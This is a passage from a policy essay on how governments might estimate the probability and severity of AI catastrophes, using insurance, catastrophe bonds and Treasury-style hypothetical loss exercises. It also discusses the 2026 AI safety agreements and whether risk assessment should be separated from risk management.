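Insurance premiums also contain an estimate of risk. If insurers charge $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover against a total loss, and expect to spend half the premium on claims, they put the annual chance of the loss at 1%. For AI disasters, however, insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data on large ones. It also says that in 2025 OpenAI reportedly couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat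 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security.

A catastrophe bond might attract more money. Investors receive high interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how such bonds could cover extreme AI losses. If investors accepted an extra 4% a year for a bond that would become worthless after a specified AI disaster, they would presumably think the annual probability of that disaster was below 4%.

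Neither insurance nor bonds can extend this to extinction. An insurer can't lose more than it has. If it has $50 billion, it would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in human extinction, so its premium can't reflect the difference. Governments can cover larger losses, and Trout (2024) proposes that they insure AI disasters and charge developers according to risk. But Trout acknowledges that governments are also "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning that nobody could make them pay. Governments would still need an outside estimate to set the charge.

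*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026), led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, proposes another way to use insurers' skills. The US government would describe hypothetical AI disasters and require insurers to estimate the losses. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism. Under a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and it now also has them estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack.

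In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the time the cloud service takes to recover. The insurers then estimate property damage, lost business and injury claims, and how much of the cost would fall on the government. In an earlier scenario involving attacks on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues put the cost of the whole terrorism program at only $4 million to $7 million a year.

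The exercise would improve estimates of severity but not of probability, because insurers have to assume that the attack has happened. Suppose they estimate that an AI attack on the banking system would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year if the annual chance of the attack is 0.1%, but $20 billion if it is 10%, and their answers would not help a regulator choose between those probabilities.

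Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to draw attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. This seems optimistic because in the terrorism program the government chooses the scenario and asks what it would cost, not whether it is plausible. They concede that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would be much harder to price than one attack in Virginia. Even so, the exercise could show which events would exceed a budget's severity cut-off, and might reveal weaknesses that governments could fix before a real attack.

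### The agreements of 2026

None of the AI commitments that governments and companies made in 2026 created a common estimator. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

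These auditors could see evidence that no international panel has. But each company will hire its own, and an auditor that depends on a client for future work has a reason not to upset it. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds and many of the ratings proved far too high. The auditors could be more useful to an estimator if a public body assigned them to companies and required every auditor to report the same measurements.

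Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common risk limits. The signatories would therefore have no agreed limit to compare an estimate with.

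UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the UN panel's report came out in July (UN News, 2026). On November 23, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and could inform the framework if it appears early enough. The UN also has a forum for the negotiations, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all its members together for the first time in Geneva in the summer (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

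The two leading AI powers favor different forums. The United States has relied on agreements with its own companies and voted against the UN panel. China supports the panel and is also promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization. A technical agreement between them might be easier to reach than a shared institution. Each country could make its own estimate, but they would agree on the event to estimate, the period to cover and the form of the answer, so that the results could at least be compared.

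### Separating the estimate from the limit

Many governments try to separate the scientists who assess a danger from the officials who decide what to do about it. After the mad cow disease crisis, the European Union created a food safety authority to assess risks, while the European Commission and member states decide what to allow. The IPCC and both AI panels follow a similar rule and avoid recommending policies.

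The main argument for separation is that a body with both jobs can adjust the estimate to get the decision it wants. If officials want to approve a project with an estimated risk of 2% under a limit of 1%, they can raise the limit, which the public would notice, or find reasons to halve the estimate, which few outsiders could check. Separation also means that people whom voters can remove decide how much danger to accept. Scientists have no special authority to decide, for example, whether a cure for cancer is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction.

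Separating assessment from enforcement may also improve access to evidence. American pilots report mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, which could punish them. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on this system. In AI, the same part of government may both test a model and restrict it. The US Commerce Department, which houses the country's AI testing center, forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, Scribner reports. A company that expects test results to lead directly to such an order has a reason to share as little as possible.

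The objection is that nobody can estimate the risk without making some of the decisions that separation is supposed to leave to governments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide when evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A panel estimating AI risk would have to decide how much to add for dangers nobody has thought of, and whether to report a median or a mean. In the earlier example of three experts, the project passed on the median and failed on the mean, so the panel's choice would in effect decide whether the project went ahead.

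The estimate also depends on whether governments will enforce the limit, because AI development is less dangerous if they will stop every project that exceeds 1% than if they will stop none. But predicting that governments will fail to enforce their own limit is a political judgment.

Completely separating risk assessment from risk management could also produce estimates that nobody can use. In 1983, the US National Research Council recommended that agencies distinguish clearly between the two, but advised against putting them in separate institutions because it thought assessors needed to talk to the officials who would use their work. Without such contact, scientists might spend two years estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 for a government that needs to know whether to allow a model next month.

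These objections are a reason to settle the value judgments in advance. Before anyone has seen an estimate, governments could define the catastrophe and the period, say which policies the estimators should assume, choose between the median and the mean, and specify how cautious to be when evidence is missing. Each estimator would publish a figure and the reasons for it, and governments would have to vote openly to depart from the agreed rules. Some judgments would still fall to the scientists, but officials would find it harder to present a decision to accept more risk as a scientific finding.
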